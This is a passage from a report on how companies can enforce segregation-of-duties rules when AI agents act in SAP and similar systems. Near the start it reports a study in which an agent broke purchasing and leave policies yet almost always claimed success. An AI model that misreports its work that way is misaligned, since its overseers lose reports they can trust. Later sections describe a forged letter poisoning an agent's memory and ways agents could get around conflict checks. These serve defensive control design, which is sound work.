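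Odoo rejected malformed requests and obviously invalid entries, but it didn't flag violations of the company's policies. The agent had to check for those itself. It did well on easy tasks and worse as the number of constraints grew, but it almost always reported success. In one task, where it was supposed to buy only from American vendors, it ignored the country field in the vendor records and looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the vendors' names. In others, it ignored a rule that vacation days must be consecutive, or dropped margin and lead-time requirements that it had read correctly from the system.

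A policy engine could have enforced some of these rules. Checking the rule about American vendors takes one lookup of the vendor's country, and checking the margin rule takes the order's price and cost. But to enforce the instruction to minimize procurement costs, the engine would have to compare every possible plan before judging a single purchase.

None of the policies concerned segregation of duties, and the system was Odoo, not SAP. Newer models would probably break fewer rules, but that wouldn't change which rules the software checks. SAP has many controls of its own, but according to conference slides from Mastering SAP (2023), many configurable controls are off by default, default tolerances are too high for most companies, and users can bypass warning messages. A warning alone is a weak defense against an agent that keeps trying until a call succeeds.

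### Which conflicts should stay at assignment

When companies assign access, they should keep checking for conflicts with no shared record, and they should treat user administration and most other critical actions the same way. A transaction rule would either block the agent's whole duty or miss the conflict. Withholding the access also leaves employees little extra work. In a company that pays monthly, employees open a new posting period 12 times a year and start 12 regular payroll runs, so an agent that could do both would save them about 24 short tasks a year.

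There is also good reason to keep payroll runs away from any agent that changes pay data, even though an engine could hold each run for review. Conflicts that span systems should be decided when access is assigned until the company has matched both accounts and records across those systems, because a partial match lets conflicts through without warning.

Transaction rules work best for the conflict between purchase orders and goods receipts, and for the conflict between vendor changes and payments if the engine can check the payment proposal. The access risk analysis will still report the conflict on the agent's account, so the risk owner has to record the transaction rule as the reason for leaving the access in place.

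## Whose action it is when an agent works for someone

The policy written for the agent AP-01 matched steps by agent account. But when an employee asks an agent to create a vendor, the action could belong to either the agent or the employee, and a conflict rule gives different results depending on which one the company picks. People who treat agents as users tend to pick the agent's account, because the access risk analysis examines accounts. KPMG's concern about orchestration suggests a third option, which is to attribute the steps of several agents to the single request that led to them.

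### Which identity reaches SAP

When a program calls SAP on somebody's behalf, it usually presents a token, a signed record that identifies the caller. The token has a subject, the party whose rights apply, and sometimes an actor, the party using those rights. Suppose Ana asks an agent called AP-01 to do something in SAP. In simplified form, the token could contain any of the following:

```
user's identity only:    subject = Ana
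agent's own account:     subject = AP-01
both:                    subject = Ana,  actor = AP-01
```

SAP calls it principal propagation when a program carries the user's identity through to the application. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard for trading one token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If an agent working for Ana impersonates her, the receiving system can't tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and acts as her representative.

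*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends delegation, because a token with both the agent's and the person's identities lets auditors link the two from the first step. AWS's *Separate agent and human user permission* agrees and warns against letting agents reuse people's credentials, because nobody can then tell the agent's actions from the person's in the logs. But products may record the two identities differently. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) notes that existing standards don't define one consistent form for them.

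### One request followed through its tokens

If Ana asks Joule to create a vendor, SAP describes the following path:

1. Joule finds that Ana has no active session and sends her to SAP's authentication service, which often passes her on to her company's own login page.
2. After she logs in, the authentication service issues a token for Joule.
3. Joule looks up Ana's roles to find which functions she may use in this session.
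4. When she makes her request, another SAP service trades the Joule token for one that the target application accepts.
5. Joule calls the application in Ana's name, and the application responds according to her access.

AWS's single sign-on design for SAP reaches a similar result with other components. Ana uses Amazon Quick, an AI assistant, and her company manages logins with Microsoft Entra ID. According to AWS, the request passes through these steps:

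1. Ana signs in through Entra ID, and Quick receives a token that is valid only for AWS's server for SAP.
2. AWS's hosting service checks the token and logs Ana's access.
3. The server trades the token at Entra ID for a second one, valid only for SAP.
4. SAP checks who issued the second token, whom it is for and whether the signature is genuine.
5. SAP reads the email address in the token and finds the SAP user with the same address.
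6. SAP applies that user's authorizations and logs the action under her name.

SAP finds the user by email address alone, so an error in one user record could lead it to attribute Ana's vendor to somebody else.

AWS offers the log entry under Ana's name as proof that the design works. That entry is also enough for a rule that matches people. But nothing in AWS's description suggests that the entry shows whether Ana created the vendor on a screen or the agent did it for her. To find out, a company would have to compare SAP's log with the one from AWS's hosting service.

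For Joule Agents, SAP promises a record of both the agent and the delegating user, although its description of Joule's tokens mentions only calls made in the user's name. A company that needs both names should create a dummy vendor through the agent it plans to use and check which names appear in the vendor's change history.

### Three definitions tested on four cases

The acting party in a conflict rule could be any of these:

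- The agent account that made the call.
- The delegating person, on whose behalf the agent made it.
- The original request, so that all steps that follow from one instruction count as one party's work.

In each case below, somebody or something creates a vendor and then pays it. The second column gives the outcome that serves the purpose of segregation of duties.

| Case | Right outcome | Agent account | Delegating person | Original request |
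|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asks an agent to create the vendor, and Ben asks the same agent to pay it | Allow | Refuse (wrong) | Allow | Allow |
| Ana asks one agent to create the vendor and another to pay it | Refuse | Allow (wrong) | Refuse | Allow (wrong) |
| Ana makes one request, and an orchestrating agent splits it between two others | Refuse | Allow (wrong) | Refuse, if both calls carry Ana's identity | Refuse |
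| A scheduled agent creates the vendor on Monday and pays it on Thursday, with no user behind it | Refuse | Refuse | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong) |

#### Ana and Ben share an agent

Two people have each asked for one step, so the duties are separate, but the agent-account definition still blocks the payment. In the earlier example, where one agent handled every invoice, an account-based rule without the mirror rule blocked about 2,400 invoices a year. Matching by person would let nearly all of those invoices through if different clerks maintain vendors and post invoices.

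One reason to hesitate is memory, which SAP's identity specialists list among the traits of agents. If a forged letter in Ana's session leads the agent to save a note that this vendor needs no further checks, the note could influence the agent when Ben asks for the payment. The case is safe to allow only if the agent keeps its memory of Ana's work separate from Ben's, or if Ben checks the vendor himself.

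#### Ana uses two agents

The account-based definition fails here because two accounts did the work, and the original-request definition fails because Ana made two requests. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents that uses session history to reject prohibited combinations of actions. If its history ends with the session, Ana could get past it by opening a new one.

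#### An orchestrator splits the request

The person-based definition works here if the person remains the subject at each hand-off between agents. Ping Identity's *Identity for AI* describes such a design, in which each agent adds itself as an actor. SAP would then receive two calls with Ana as the subject, and the rule would block the second.

Other hand-offs don't pass on Ana's identity. SAP's tutorial on protecting an agent that Joule calls uses a token that identifies the calling application, not the end user, and SAP treats passing on the user's identity as a separate pattern. SAP's support note *Principal Propagation Not Working Between Service Cloud V2 and Cloud Integration (CPI)* describes integration software that receives calls under a technical user instead of the business user. If that happened to both halves of Ana's request, the person-based rule would have no person to match.

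A token can list earlier actors, such as the orchestrator, inside the current one, but a system that follows the standard by Jones and colleagues can't base access decisions on them. It may use only the subject, the other top-level fields and the current actor, and must treat earlier actors as "informational only". *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and validating the whole chain, but it is still a draft.

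A request number avoids the problem if the company puts it in a top-level field. AWS recommends passing an identifier with messages between agents so investigators can reconstruct which agent called which. For a conflict rule to work, trusted software would have to assign the number, because an agent that chose its own could give each half of the job a different number.

#### Nobody is behind the agent

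AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* covers agents triggered by a schedule, an event, an alarm or another agent. The token for such a run doesn't identify a person. In tokens from Auth0, which sells login software, the subject is the agent itself. A rule engine that looks for a delegating person finds an empty field. If the engine treats two empty fields as different people, it allows the payment, and if it treats them as the same person, it counts every unattended agent in the company as one party.

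The original-request definition does no better when the two steps happen in different runs. It would catch them only if Monday's run did both.

Some scheduled agents act for a particular person. SAP, for example, describes users granting an agent a limited part of their own permissions for unattended work. If Ana made such a grant in January and the agent creates a vendor in June, that should count as Ana's action, since otherwise she could avoid the segregation-of-duties rule by scheduling her requests. This makes Ana responsible for the vendor but doesn't prove that she wanted it. *Artificial Id* (2026) argues that when an agent chooses its own next steps, its possession of a user's credential isn't enough evidence that the user authorized a particular action.

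### When the user already has the conflict

SAP's subset rule can't remove a conflict the user already has, because the subset can include both conflicting permissions. For example, if Ana works in a two-person office where the company lets her both create and pay vendors, the rule allows her agent to do both too.

The conflict comes from the combined access of everything that works for Ana. If the company split the two permissions between two agents, she could still complete the whole sequence by asking each in turn.

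For employees without a conflict, principal propagation already prevents most segregation-of-duties violations. If Ana may create vendors but not pay them, SAP rejects the payment call whichever agent makes it for her, so the second and third cases never arise. By the earlier proof, a person who has never had access to both functions can't break the transaction rule. Matching by person therefore affects only people whose conflicts the company tolerates, people who have changed jobs, and agents that don't carry a user's identity.

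This protection disappears when agents use their own accounts and nobody checks the user's access. Ana might have no SAP permissions and still have one agent create a vendor and another pay it. Neither her account nor the agents' accounts would show a conflict.

### Why a shared service account defeats all three

According to AWS, many early connections between AI assistants and SAP send every request through one technical user. SAP then can't authorize or audit the person who made the request, and the company has to store a standing password for the account.

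Suppose 200 employees and 12 agents all reach SAP through an account called SVC_AI. Each definition then fails on SAP's records:

- Under the agent-account definition, all 12 agents are one party, so the rule refuses a payment by one agent because an unrelated agent created the vendor.
- Under the delegating-person definition, there is no person to match, because every entry shows SVC_AI.
- Under the original-request definition, nothing links an entry to the request behind it, unless the company adds a request number.

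The first failure is the easiest to notice, and it may lead to the worst outcome. After a few days of refused payments, someone will probably exempt SVC_AI from the rule, which will then no longer block anything SVC_AI does.

A policy engine in front of the shared account could still work if it received Ana's token and kept its own history, but any program with the account's password could bypass it. SAP would also apply SVC_AI's authorizations instead of Ana's, so the engine would have to enforce every limit on her access. SAP's design for agents built on Microsoft's Copilot Studio avoids shared accounts by running each tool call with the signed-in user's permissions.

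### A combined rule

No single definition gets all four cases right, but a combination does if the agent's owner is also known. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a right to act for a limited time. In its example, Alice owns an agent and may let it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. She remains the owner after the right to trade expires. The paper concerns decentralized systems and doesn't discuss ERP software, but its distinction means that a run nobody requested can be attributed to the agent's owner.

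```
responsible person = the person who delegated the step,
                     or the agent's owner if nobody did

two steps on the same vendor count as one party's work if
    the responsible person is the same, or
    the original request is the same, or
    nobody delegated either step and the agent account is the same
```

When Ana and Ben share an agent, none of the three conditions holds, so the engine allows the payment. Ana's use of two agents meets the first condition. The orchestrator's split meets the second if the request number is kept, even if a hand-off drops Ana's name. The scheduled agent meets the third and usually the first. The third matters if the agent's owner changes between Monday and Thursday.

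Ownership also closes a loophole that the four cases don't show. Ana could instruct her own scheduled agent to create a vendor overnight, then pay the vendor herself in the morning. A rule that fell back on the agent's account would treat the account and Ana as two parties and allow the payment. Ownership attributes both steps to Ana.

#### What the combination costs

The engine has to receive the delegating person, the agent account and the request number with every call, and look up the owner. It has to store all four because SAP's own log may show only one name. Every hand-off has to preserve this information, including those through products the company didn't build.

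When a call arrives without a person's identity, the engine should fall back on the agent's owner only if the company has registered the agent as unattended. Otherwise, it should refuse or hold the call. This makes it visible when a hand-off loses the person's identity, though some work will stop while the company repairs its connections.

If one IT manager owns all of a company's unattended agents, the rule treats them as a single party, so an agent that pays vendors can't pay any vendor that another agent created. The company would need different owners for agents with conflicting duties.

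The original-request condition can also block legitimate work. Suppose Ana asks for a new supplier and its first payment in one instruction, and the workflow sends the payment to Ben for approval. He checks the bank details and approves it. The new supplier and the payment belong to the same request, so the engine blocks the payment even though a second person approved it. To avoid this, the company could have the approval service issue a new request number when Ben approves, with him as the responsible person.

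A company whose agents all act in a signed-in user's name, with no scheduled runs, can start with only the delegating person's name. SAP already stores it, so this adds little work. The company would need the rest once it introduced unattended agents or hand-offs that might lose the user's identity. SAP's Joule Studio already lets companies build background workflows that run on schedules or events.

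### Evidence that would settle the choice

The most useful evidence would come from a company's own records. The company could log all four fields for a few months without enforcing anything, then apply each definition to every pair of steps on the same vendor. Most pairs would get the same result under every definition. For the rest, someone who knows the process would judge whether one party controlled both steps, without knowing which definition refused the pair. If the combined rule refused 60 pairs that the person-based rule allowed, and the reviewer judged 55 of them harmless, the simpler person-based rule would be better for that company.

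Testing whether identities survive hand-offs is easier. A company could send 300 requests from a known user through each route and check which identity fields arrive. If none is ever missing, it can be about 95% confident that the route loses them in fewer than 1% of requests. The test has to use the production route. According to *Changes in a case updated by CX AI Toolkit*, a support note about another SAP product, changes made from the agent's test screen appear under the tester's name instead of the configured technical user's, which SAP describes as standard behavior. A tester who saw this might wrongly conclude that the agent passes on its users' identities everywhere.

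Published benchmarks don't yet test for segregation-of-duties conflicts. *MasDrift* (2026) measures whether authorization is preserved across different arrangements of agents. In one example, which involves vendor payments, the policy lets the agents use six of 12 tools without asking, requires the user's approval before they use another four, and prohibits the other two. After one approval by one user, the agents may both issue the payments and post them to the general ledger. GAO's standards would separate custody of money from accounting for it, although ERP software often records payments automatically. An agent could therefore follow the benchmark's policy and still combine duties that a rule library keeps separate.

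A benchmark for this question would keep the hand-offs but add a second user, a second request and a scheduled run. It should also include the forged letter from the first case, tested with and without shared memory between Ana's and Ben's sessions. If the agent paid the false vendor more often with shared memory, the agent account should count as a party even when two different people gave the orders.

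## What becomes of mitigating controls and emergency access

When a policy engine checks a company's agents' transactions, it will refuse some steps that the company already tolerates under a mitigating control, such as letting Ana both create and pay vendors in a two-person office. Companies designed mitigating controls and emergency access for employees, and some of these arrangements stop working when an agent does the job.

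### How SAP records a mitigating control

SAP's training lesson *Mitigating Risks* recommends mitigation only as a last resort, when the company can't divide the duties. Business process owners design the control, and senior officers help approve it. The company then records the control in a catalog with the access risks it covers, an approver, and a monitor who checks that it works.

A control does nothing for a user until somebody assigns it. SAP's *Mitigated Users*, from the documentation for an older release, lists the fields of an assignment. For the invoice agent AP-01, they might contain the following:

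```
access risk:  vendor maintenance / invoice processing
control:      MC-12, monthly comparison of changed vendors and invoices
monitor:      Carla
system:       S/4HANA production
user:         AP-01
valid from:   January 1
valid to:     December 31
status:       active
```

None of these fields refers to a vendor, an amount or an invoice, so a policy engine can't use the record to decide whether to allow a call. Somebody has to read the description of MC-12 to work out what Carla does each month, and somebody has to make sure she does it. In SAP's cloud product, a scheduled job lists the controls that are due for monitoring, and the monitor tests each one, decides whether it passed and documents the result. The assignment doesn't remove any of AP-01's access.

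SAP lets companies assign a control to a whole access risk or to a single rule within it. The narrower choice suits agents. AP-01 matched only one of the four rules, the pair of OData services, so a control on that rule alone should leave the other three active. If someone later gave AP-01 the transaction code FK02, the analysis should report a new conflict. Companies can also assign a control to many users in one step, so Carla could end up monitoring 50 agents. SAP offers a workflow that sends each assignment to the control's approver, but companies have to configure it.

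The user field determines whether a mitigating control covers an agent's actions. If Ana's agent works in her name, SAP logs its postings as hers, and her existing control covers them without anyone deciding that it should. If the agent has its own account, her control doesn't cover it, and the analysis reports an open conflict. The open conflict is better because somebody has to consider it.

### Converting each kind of mitigation

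Several mitigating controls that depend on a person's attention can become preventive when a policy engine applies them.

| Mitigation | Example for a clerk | What it becomes for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amount limit | She may pay vendors she created, up to $1,000 an invoice | A condition on the amount in the call |
| Second approver | A manager signs her first payment to each new vendor | A hold until the manager decides |
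| Exemption | She covers both duties while a colleague is on leave | An exception that names the rule and the agent, with an end date |
| Report | A reviewer compares her vendor changes with her invoices each month | A report, which may come too late |

An amount limit is the easiest to convert, but it belongs inside the conflict rule, where it narrows what the rule refuses:

```
refuse post_invoice when caller_changed_this_vendor is true
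                    and amount > 1,000
```

The engine has to convert foreign currencies before comparing amounts. It also needs a running total for each vendor, so that an agent can't get around the limit with many small invoices.

In Cedar, a policy that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it, so a company has to write any exemption into the conflict rule itself. This is useful because it keeps each exemption next to the rule it weakens. The exemption should name one rule, one agent and an end date. If the company instead exempts the agent's account from all rules, nobody will be able to tell later which conflict the exemption was meant for.

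When a control assignment in SAP expires, the user keeps the access. Mastering SAP describes how an administrator then deletes the assignment if the conflict has gone, or considers extending it if the conflict remains. But when an exception in a policy engine expires, the agent's next call fails. That is safer, but the failure may come on a busy day, when whoever is on duty will be tempted to extend the exception without reviewing it. Warning the risk owner two weeks before the end date would give them time to decide.

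Some mitigating controls don't work for agents. Companies sometimes require staff who handle money to take two consecutive weeks of leave, so that a substitute can notice anything odd. An agent takes no leave, and a substitute running the same model would probably not notice much. If a company tolerates a clerk's conflicting access mainly because of such a rule, it has no mitigation for an agent with the same access and should remove that access from the agent.

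### A trade override

*A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* describes a trading agent whose trades can be held for a second approver. The service that checks the trades stores the fund's limits on carbon intensity, high-intensity holdings and the size of any one holding, so neither the model nor the request can change them. It checks each trade again on submission, regardless of what the agent found earlier. If the trade breaches the mandate and the request asks for an override, the service holds it until someone other than the submitter who has the override entitlement approves it.

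The researchers tried three approvals on a held trade.

| Who tried to approve | Has the entitlement? | Is the submitter? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio manager | No | – | Refused |
| Submitter with the override entitlement | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Compliance officer | Yes | No | Approved |

The second attempt is the important one. If the service had checked only the entitlement, a person with both powers could have submitted a bad trade and approved it, and if it had checked only that the two people were different, any colleague could have approved it. The evidence is thin because the system is a research prototype, and the attempts show that the software applies its rule but not that a compliance officer would decide well.

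In the earlier example, AP-01 tried to post an $8,200 invoice for vendor 20417 after changing the vendor's bank details. A company could hold this invoice in the same way, but the approval check would need to change. If AP-01 submits the invoice under its own account, Ana, who told it to, is not the submitter and could approve her own request. The engine should therefore compare the approver with the person responsible for the step, not with the agent's account.

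An invoice may also wait for hours, and the vendor's bank details could change again in the meantime. The architecture calls for authorizing delegated or deferred actions again when they run, so the engine should repeat its checks on release and cancel the approval if anyone has edited the vendor record since. It should also refuse an invoice that nobody has approved by a set deadline, rather than treat the lack of a response as approval.

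### When the monthly report comes too late

A monthly review is a detective control, so its value depends on how much can go wrong before the reviewer looks. In a month with 21 working days, a clerk who posts 40 invoices a day would post 840 before the review, while an agent that posts 500 a day would post 10,500.

| | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices before the monthly review | 840 | 10,500 |
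| Time to review all of them, at one minute each | 14 hours | 175 hours |
| Chance that a sample of 25 includes at least one of 10 false invoices | about 26% | about 2% |

Reviewing everything the agent posts in a month would take one employee slightly more than a working month. Reviewers usually check a sample instead, but the same ten false invoices are about 11 times harder to find among the agent's postings. If the reviewer keeps the old sample size, the control will look unchanged in SAP but find almost nothing.

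The company could cap the agent at 40 invoices a day, but that would bring the total back to 840 and remove most of the reason for having an agent. A cap on unreviewed invoices is better. If the agent had to stop at 840 until somebody reviewed them, it would reach the limit on its second day, and Carla would have to review about 12 or 13 batches a month. This could keep the risk at the clerk's level, but her total reading time would still be 175 hours.

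Shorter review cycles also reduce the number of invoices at risk without reducing the review work. They do catch problems earlier, since an invoice waits an average of ten working days for a month-end review and less than one for a daily review. The review should happen before payment, so the payment run is a better deadline than the end of the month. A company that pays its suppliers every Friday could review the agent's 2,500 postings each Thursday and still block any invoice that looks wrong.

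Software can reduce the reading by checking every posting for the conflict and passing on only the matches. If the agent had changed the vendor's record before posting 1% of its invoices, Carla would have 105 invoices to review each month. At ten minutes each, including checking the vendor's bank details, that would take 17.5 hours.

Some companies don't have usable data for checking every posting. *GRC and Risk Intelligence for SAP* (Holland, 2026), a sponsored survey of SAPinsider's readers between March and June, found that 22% of respondents tracked risk manually or in spreadsheets. If an agent at such a company posts 500 invoices a day, the company's reviewers can't keep up, so the agent probably needs a transaction rule or narrower access.

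### Products that check completed transactions

Several products look for conflicts in transactions that have already happened. SAP markets one of them, SAP Access Violation Management by Pathlock, a company that sells access-control software. Pathlock's *Enable Exception-based Access Violation Monitoring* describes a user who has to both maintain and pay vendors. The usual mitigating control compares a sample of changed vendors with the payments issued. The software instead searches the transactions for cases where one user maintained and paid the same vendor, notifies a business owner only when it finds one, and tracks the case until someone resolves it. Pathlock claims this reduces manual work and false positives, but gives no figures in that document.

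A monitor that reads SAP's records applies nearly the same history-based rule as a policy engine, but after the call instead of before it. It can therefore also catch changes that bypassed the engine, on a screen or through a forgotten interface. A company that relies on transaction rules could use the monitor to test them, because any conflict it finds is one that the engine missed or that an exception let through.

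Bowman and Scaramucci (2024), in *Substantive Testing is Not the Answer*, distinguish between what users can do and what they did. Bowman worked for Pathlock and Scaramucci for the consultancy Protiviti, and the slides promote Pathlock's product. Their example includes these conflicts:

| Conflict | Users with access to both | Users who did both | Transactions affected | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
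| Maintain suppliers, process invoices | 208 | 4 | 1,040 | $5,149,290 |
| Process invoices, process payments | 37 | 3 | 3,469 | $11,509,010 |
| Process purchase orders, process invoices | 0 | 1 | 8 | $65,000 |
| Process purchase orders, process payments | 23 | 0 | 0 | $0 |

The slides don't connect these figures to a real company, so they show what the software can report rather than how common conflicts are. In the third row, nobody had access to both functions when the analysis ran, but one user had used both, which can happen when someone changes jobs or roles.

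The first row is a poor guide to agents. The 1,040 transactions are about 1% of that process's total, which is the rate used for the 17.5 hours above. That rate depends on 204 of the 208 people never using their access in a conflicting way. An agent that handles a vendor's whole account would match far more often, and the saving in review time would shrink accordingly.

Bowman and Scaramucci acknowledge that their method can't put a value on every conflict. It usually covers only financially relevant transactions, so it leaves out risks such as user administration. It also matches by user, so it misses a conflict that Ana completes through two agents unless the company links both to her.

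Pathlock (2026) says its newer platform, Nexus, evaluates every transaction by users, bots and AI agents as it executes, "catching violations the moment they occur." The press release contains no test results and doesn't make clear whether "catching" means stopping the transaction or reporting it. A buyer should find out which, because an invoice that triggers an alert can still reach the payment run if nobody reads the alert in time. The answer matters to many SAP customers, since 40% of Holland's respondents named Pathlock or GreenLight among the third-party tools they used.

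### Emergency access for people

Some problems can't wait for an administrator to redesign a role. SAP's *Preparing Emergency Access Management* gives the example of an accountant who urgently has to correct financial documents from earlier periods. SAP calls this person a firefighter. In one version of emergency access, the firefighter borrows a special account with broad permissions, known as a firefighter ID:

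1. The firefighter requests the ID for certain dates, and the ID's owner approves the request.
2. The firefighter signs in under their own name, chooses the ID and enters a reason code, a description and the actions they plan to take.
3. SAP opens a new session under the firefighter ID and emails the controller, the person who will review it.
4. The firefighter does the work and logs off. Until then, nobody else can use the ID.
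5. SAP Access Control collects the logs, and the controller approves them or asks the firefighter for more information.

SAP's *Monitoring the Emergency Access Session* shows what a controller sees, using a session in which somebody changed a vendor's house number and phone number. The log lists each changed field with its old and new values. A separate report lists segregation-of-duties conflicts that occurred during sessions. SAP's *Performing Firefighter IDs Review* explains that the owner of a firefighter ID periodically reviews who can use it and removes people who no longer need access.

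The other version adds a role with broad permissions to the firefighter's own account. A company can use only one version at a time.

Neither version fits an agent well. SAP records changes made with a firefighter ID under that ID, not under the user's own name. If AP-01 changed vendor 20417 under an ID called FF-07 and then posted the vendor's invoice under its own account, the change history would show two parties, and the engine would allow the invoice unless the company gave it a record of who was using FF-07 at the time. SAP also has companies install code that prevents anyone from logging on to the target system directly with a firefighter ID. An agent that works through OData services would need a way around it, which would weaken the protection for everyone.

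When emergency access is granted as an added role, changes stay under the agent's own name, as conflict rules require. But SAP's setup instructions call for reason codes only with firefighter IDs. SAP detects a role-based session when the user runs a transaction that the role contains, so a company would have to test whether an agent's service call counts as running one. For agents that operate SAP through a web browser, SAP doesn't currently offer detailed logging of emergency sessions.

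SAP's cloud product has a similar service, but its sessions can run only on SAP ERP and the on-premise edition of S/4HANA, according to SAP's *Preparing the Setup of Privileged Access Management Service*.

### Emergency access for an agent

It is simpler to leave SAP's emergency access to people and give the agent a temporary exception in the policy engine, with the same information. Suppose the monthly accounts close today, both clerks are out, and the engine has refused AP-01's invoice for vendor 20417:

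```
exception:     EX-031
agent:         AP-01
rule lifted:   vendor change / invoice posting
call allowed:  post_invoice, vendor 20417, up to $8,200
reason:        accounts close today, no clerk available
requested by:  Ana
approved by:   head of accounts payable
reviewer:      Carla
ends:          after one invoice, or at 6 p.m.
```

#### Who may ask for it

A person should make the request for emergency access, even if the agent suggests it. An agent that could declare an emergency could bypass every rule that blocked it, and a forged letter marked "urgent" might be enough to make it try. SAP's *Using Privileged Access Management Service* describes how one person can already request emergency access for another in the cloud service, so SAP's customers would not find it strange for Ana to request access for AP-01.

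SAP prevents the controller of a firefighter ID from also using it. That check compares user names, and an agent's name always differs from its owner's. If Ana owns the agent AP-01, the company needs its own rule to stop her from approving or reviewing the exception.

#### Who gives the reason

Ana should write the reason, since she will have to defend it. The agent can draft the text, but its draft may repeat whatever misled it. She should also check the facts without relying on the agent. Requests to change bank details by a deadline are a common fraud technique, so a plausible reason for urgency is weak evidence that a request is legitimate.

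In SAP, the firefighter enters the planned actions as a note, and the controller can compare the note with the log later. With an agent, a policy engine can enforce the plan. EX-031 allows one kind of call for one vendor, so AP-01 can't use the emergency to fix something else. This makes an agent's emergency access much narrower than a person's.

The method works only when somebody can list the calls in advance, which an expert looking for the cause of a system failure can't do. In such cases, a person should hold the emergency access, and the agent should only read data and suggest fixes.

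#### How it ends

A firefighter's session ends at logoff, but a user of the cloud service can log on repeatedly until the validity period runs out. That may be acceptable for a person, who can do only so much in a day. An agent that makes one call per second can make 3,600 in an hour, so its exception needs a limit on calls as well as on time. The engine should enforce both limits rather than rely on the agent to report that it has finished.

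Someone then has to review what happened. In the cloud service, reviewers can add a comment and submit the review, but they can't send it back with questions, and any response to misuse has to happen outside the software. Because a comment won't stop a payment, the company should keep vendor 20417 blocked for payment until Carla has confirmed the bank details. The invoice still gets into this month's accounts, and the payment is delayed by a day or two.

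### How exceptions hollow out a rule

Each exception may be reasonable, but together they can let through most of the calls a rule would otherwise stop. Suppose 200 of the agents' calls match the vendor rule every month. The company adds two exceptions a month and never removes any, and each exception lets another five matching calls through per month. After a year, 24 exceptions let 120 calls through each month, and the rule stops only 80. If each exception expired after three months, no more than six would be active at once, letting through at most 30 calls a month.

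The text of the rule has barely changed since the first day, and the engine still applies it. If the company counts refusals, it will see them fall from 200 a month to 80, which looks like better behavior by the agents.

The company should track the share of matching calls that went through under an exception. In this example, the share rises from zero to 60% over the year, or to 15% if exceptions expire. The company should also calculate it by value, because one exception for a large supplier can matter more than 20 for small ones. The count should include calls under emergency exceptions but not calls that a second person approved after a hold, since the rule worked as intended in those cases.

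If the company writes exceptions into the conflict rule, the engine can't count exempted calls, because they no longer match the rule. The company can count them by running a second copy of the rule that has no exceptions and only logs its matches. The calls that match only this copy are the ones the exceptions let through.

SAP's own measures won't show it. SAP Access Control can display the number of mitigations over time, which helps to reveal a buildup, but it counts control assignments and not the transactions that took place under them. The cloud product has an optional risk score, and SAP gives the formula:

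(total roles + used roles + risks) − mitigated risks = risk score

With equal weights, an agent with three roles, all in use, and no conflicts scores 3 + 3 + 0 − 0 = 6. The same agent with four conflicts, each with a mitigating control, would score 3 + 3 + 4 − 4 = 6. The score treats a conflict with a control as no conflict, even if the monitor has never performed the review. Bowman and Scaramucci list controls that nobody performs regularly among the problems they associate with well-run SAP environments, along with the use of emergency access as a cure-all for conflicts. They sell an alternative, but a company can check their claim about controls by comparing the reviews due last quarter with those completed.

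Emergency access needs a separate count because each session can look justified on its own. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes advice on managing software accounts, lists signs that emergency access has become routine: repeated approvals for the same users, long-lasting elevated roles, weak follow-up, and logged exceptions that nobody retired. If AP-01 needs an emergency exception at the end of every month, the company has too few people who can post invoices on that day.

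A company could agree in advance that the risk owner must make a change if, for example, more than a fifth of matching calls go through under exceptions for two months running. If the rule is too broad, as when it blocks payments that a second person has already checked, the owner should rewrite it. If the rule is right but the agent constantly needs both duties, the owner should divide the work differently or remove one of the permissions.

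SAPinsider reports that mainstream maintenance for SAP's current governance suite, version 12.0, ends in 2027, and that SAP is positioning a new version for its HANA database as the successor. Companies that move will have to decide which control assignments to carry over, which gives them a chance to clear out old exceptions. They could start with the assignments that cover agents and check who last performed the review for each.

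## What auditors test and what they accept

Auditors also want to know whether anybody performed the review behind a mitigating control, but for a narrower reason than the risk owner. They are assessing whether the company's published accounts could be wrong by an amount that matters to investors. The accounts payable processor in Florida cost her employer about $1.76 million. At a company with billions in revenue, a loss of that size might not change the auditor's opinion.

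US law requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting, the processes meant to keep its published accounts reliable. Larger public companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for that audit in *AS 2201*, which doesn't mention AI agents but is general enough that auditors can apply most of it to an agent's conflict rule.

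### How auditors test a control

For each important account, an auditor asks where a material misstatement (an error large enough to matter to investors) could arise, then tests the controls that guard against it. To learn the process, the auditor usually does a walkthrough, following one transaction from start to finish and questioning staff along the way. Questioning is less useful when an agent handled the transaction, because the agent's explanation of what it did is only more model output. The auditor has to rely more on logs and on the people who configured the agent.

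The auditor tests both the design and the operating effectiveness of each selected control. The design is effective if the control would prevent or detect material errors or fraud when operated as intended. The operation is effective if the control did work as intended and the person performing it had the necessary authority and competence. For example, a conflict rule that compares invoice numbers instead of vendor numbers has a design failure, while a correct rule that stopped running after a software update has an operating failure.

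AS 2201 ranks the auditor's methods by how much evidence they usually produce. From least to most, they are asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking people is never enough by itself.

Auditors can often do less work on automated controls because these aren't prone to human lapses. The standard generally treats them as lower risk if the company's IT general controls work. IT general controls govern who can change programs, who can use them and how the company runs its computer systems. If they are effective and an automated control hasn't changed since the auditor last tested it, the auditor may rely on the earlier test, a strategy called benchmarking. The PCAOB cautions that a control may depend on data stored elsewhere, such as a table of rates used to calculate interest income. A conflict rule depends on the history of earlier steps,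 the list of agents' owners and the list of exceptions, all of which can change while the rule's text stays the same.

The standard doesn't favor assignment-time checks over transaction-time checks. Auditors choose which controls to test by whether they address the risk, regardless of whether the company calls them preventive or detective. But assignment-time checks take considerably less testing. If a company withholds one of the two conflicting permissions from an agent, the auditor needs a reliable access report and evidence that nobody could have changed the access improperly. If a company has both kinds of check, the auditor doesn't have to test the redundant one.

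### How a conflict becomes a material weakness

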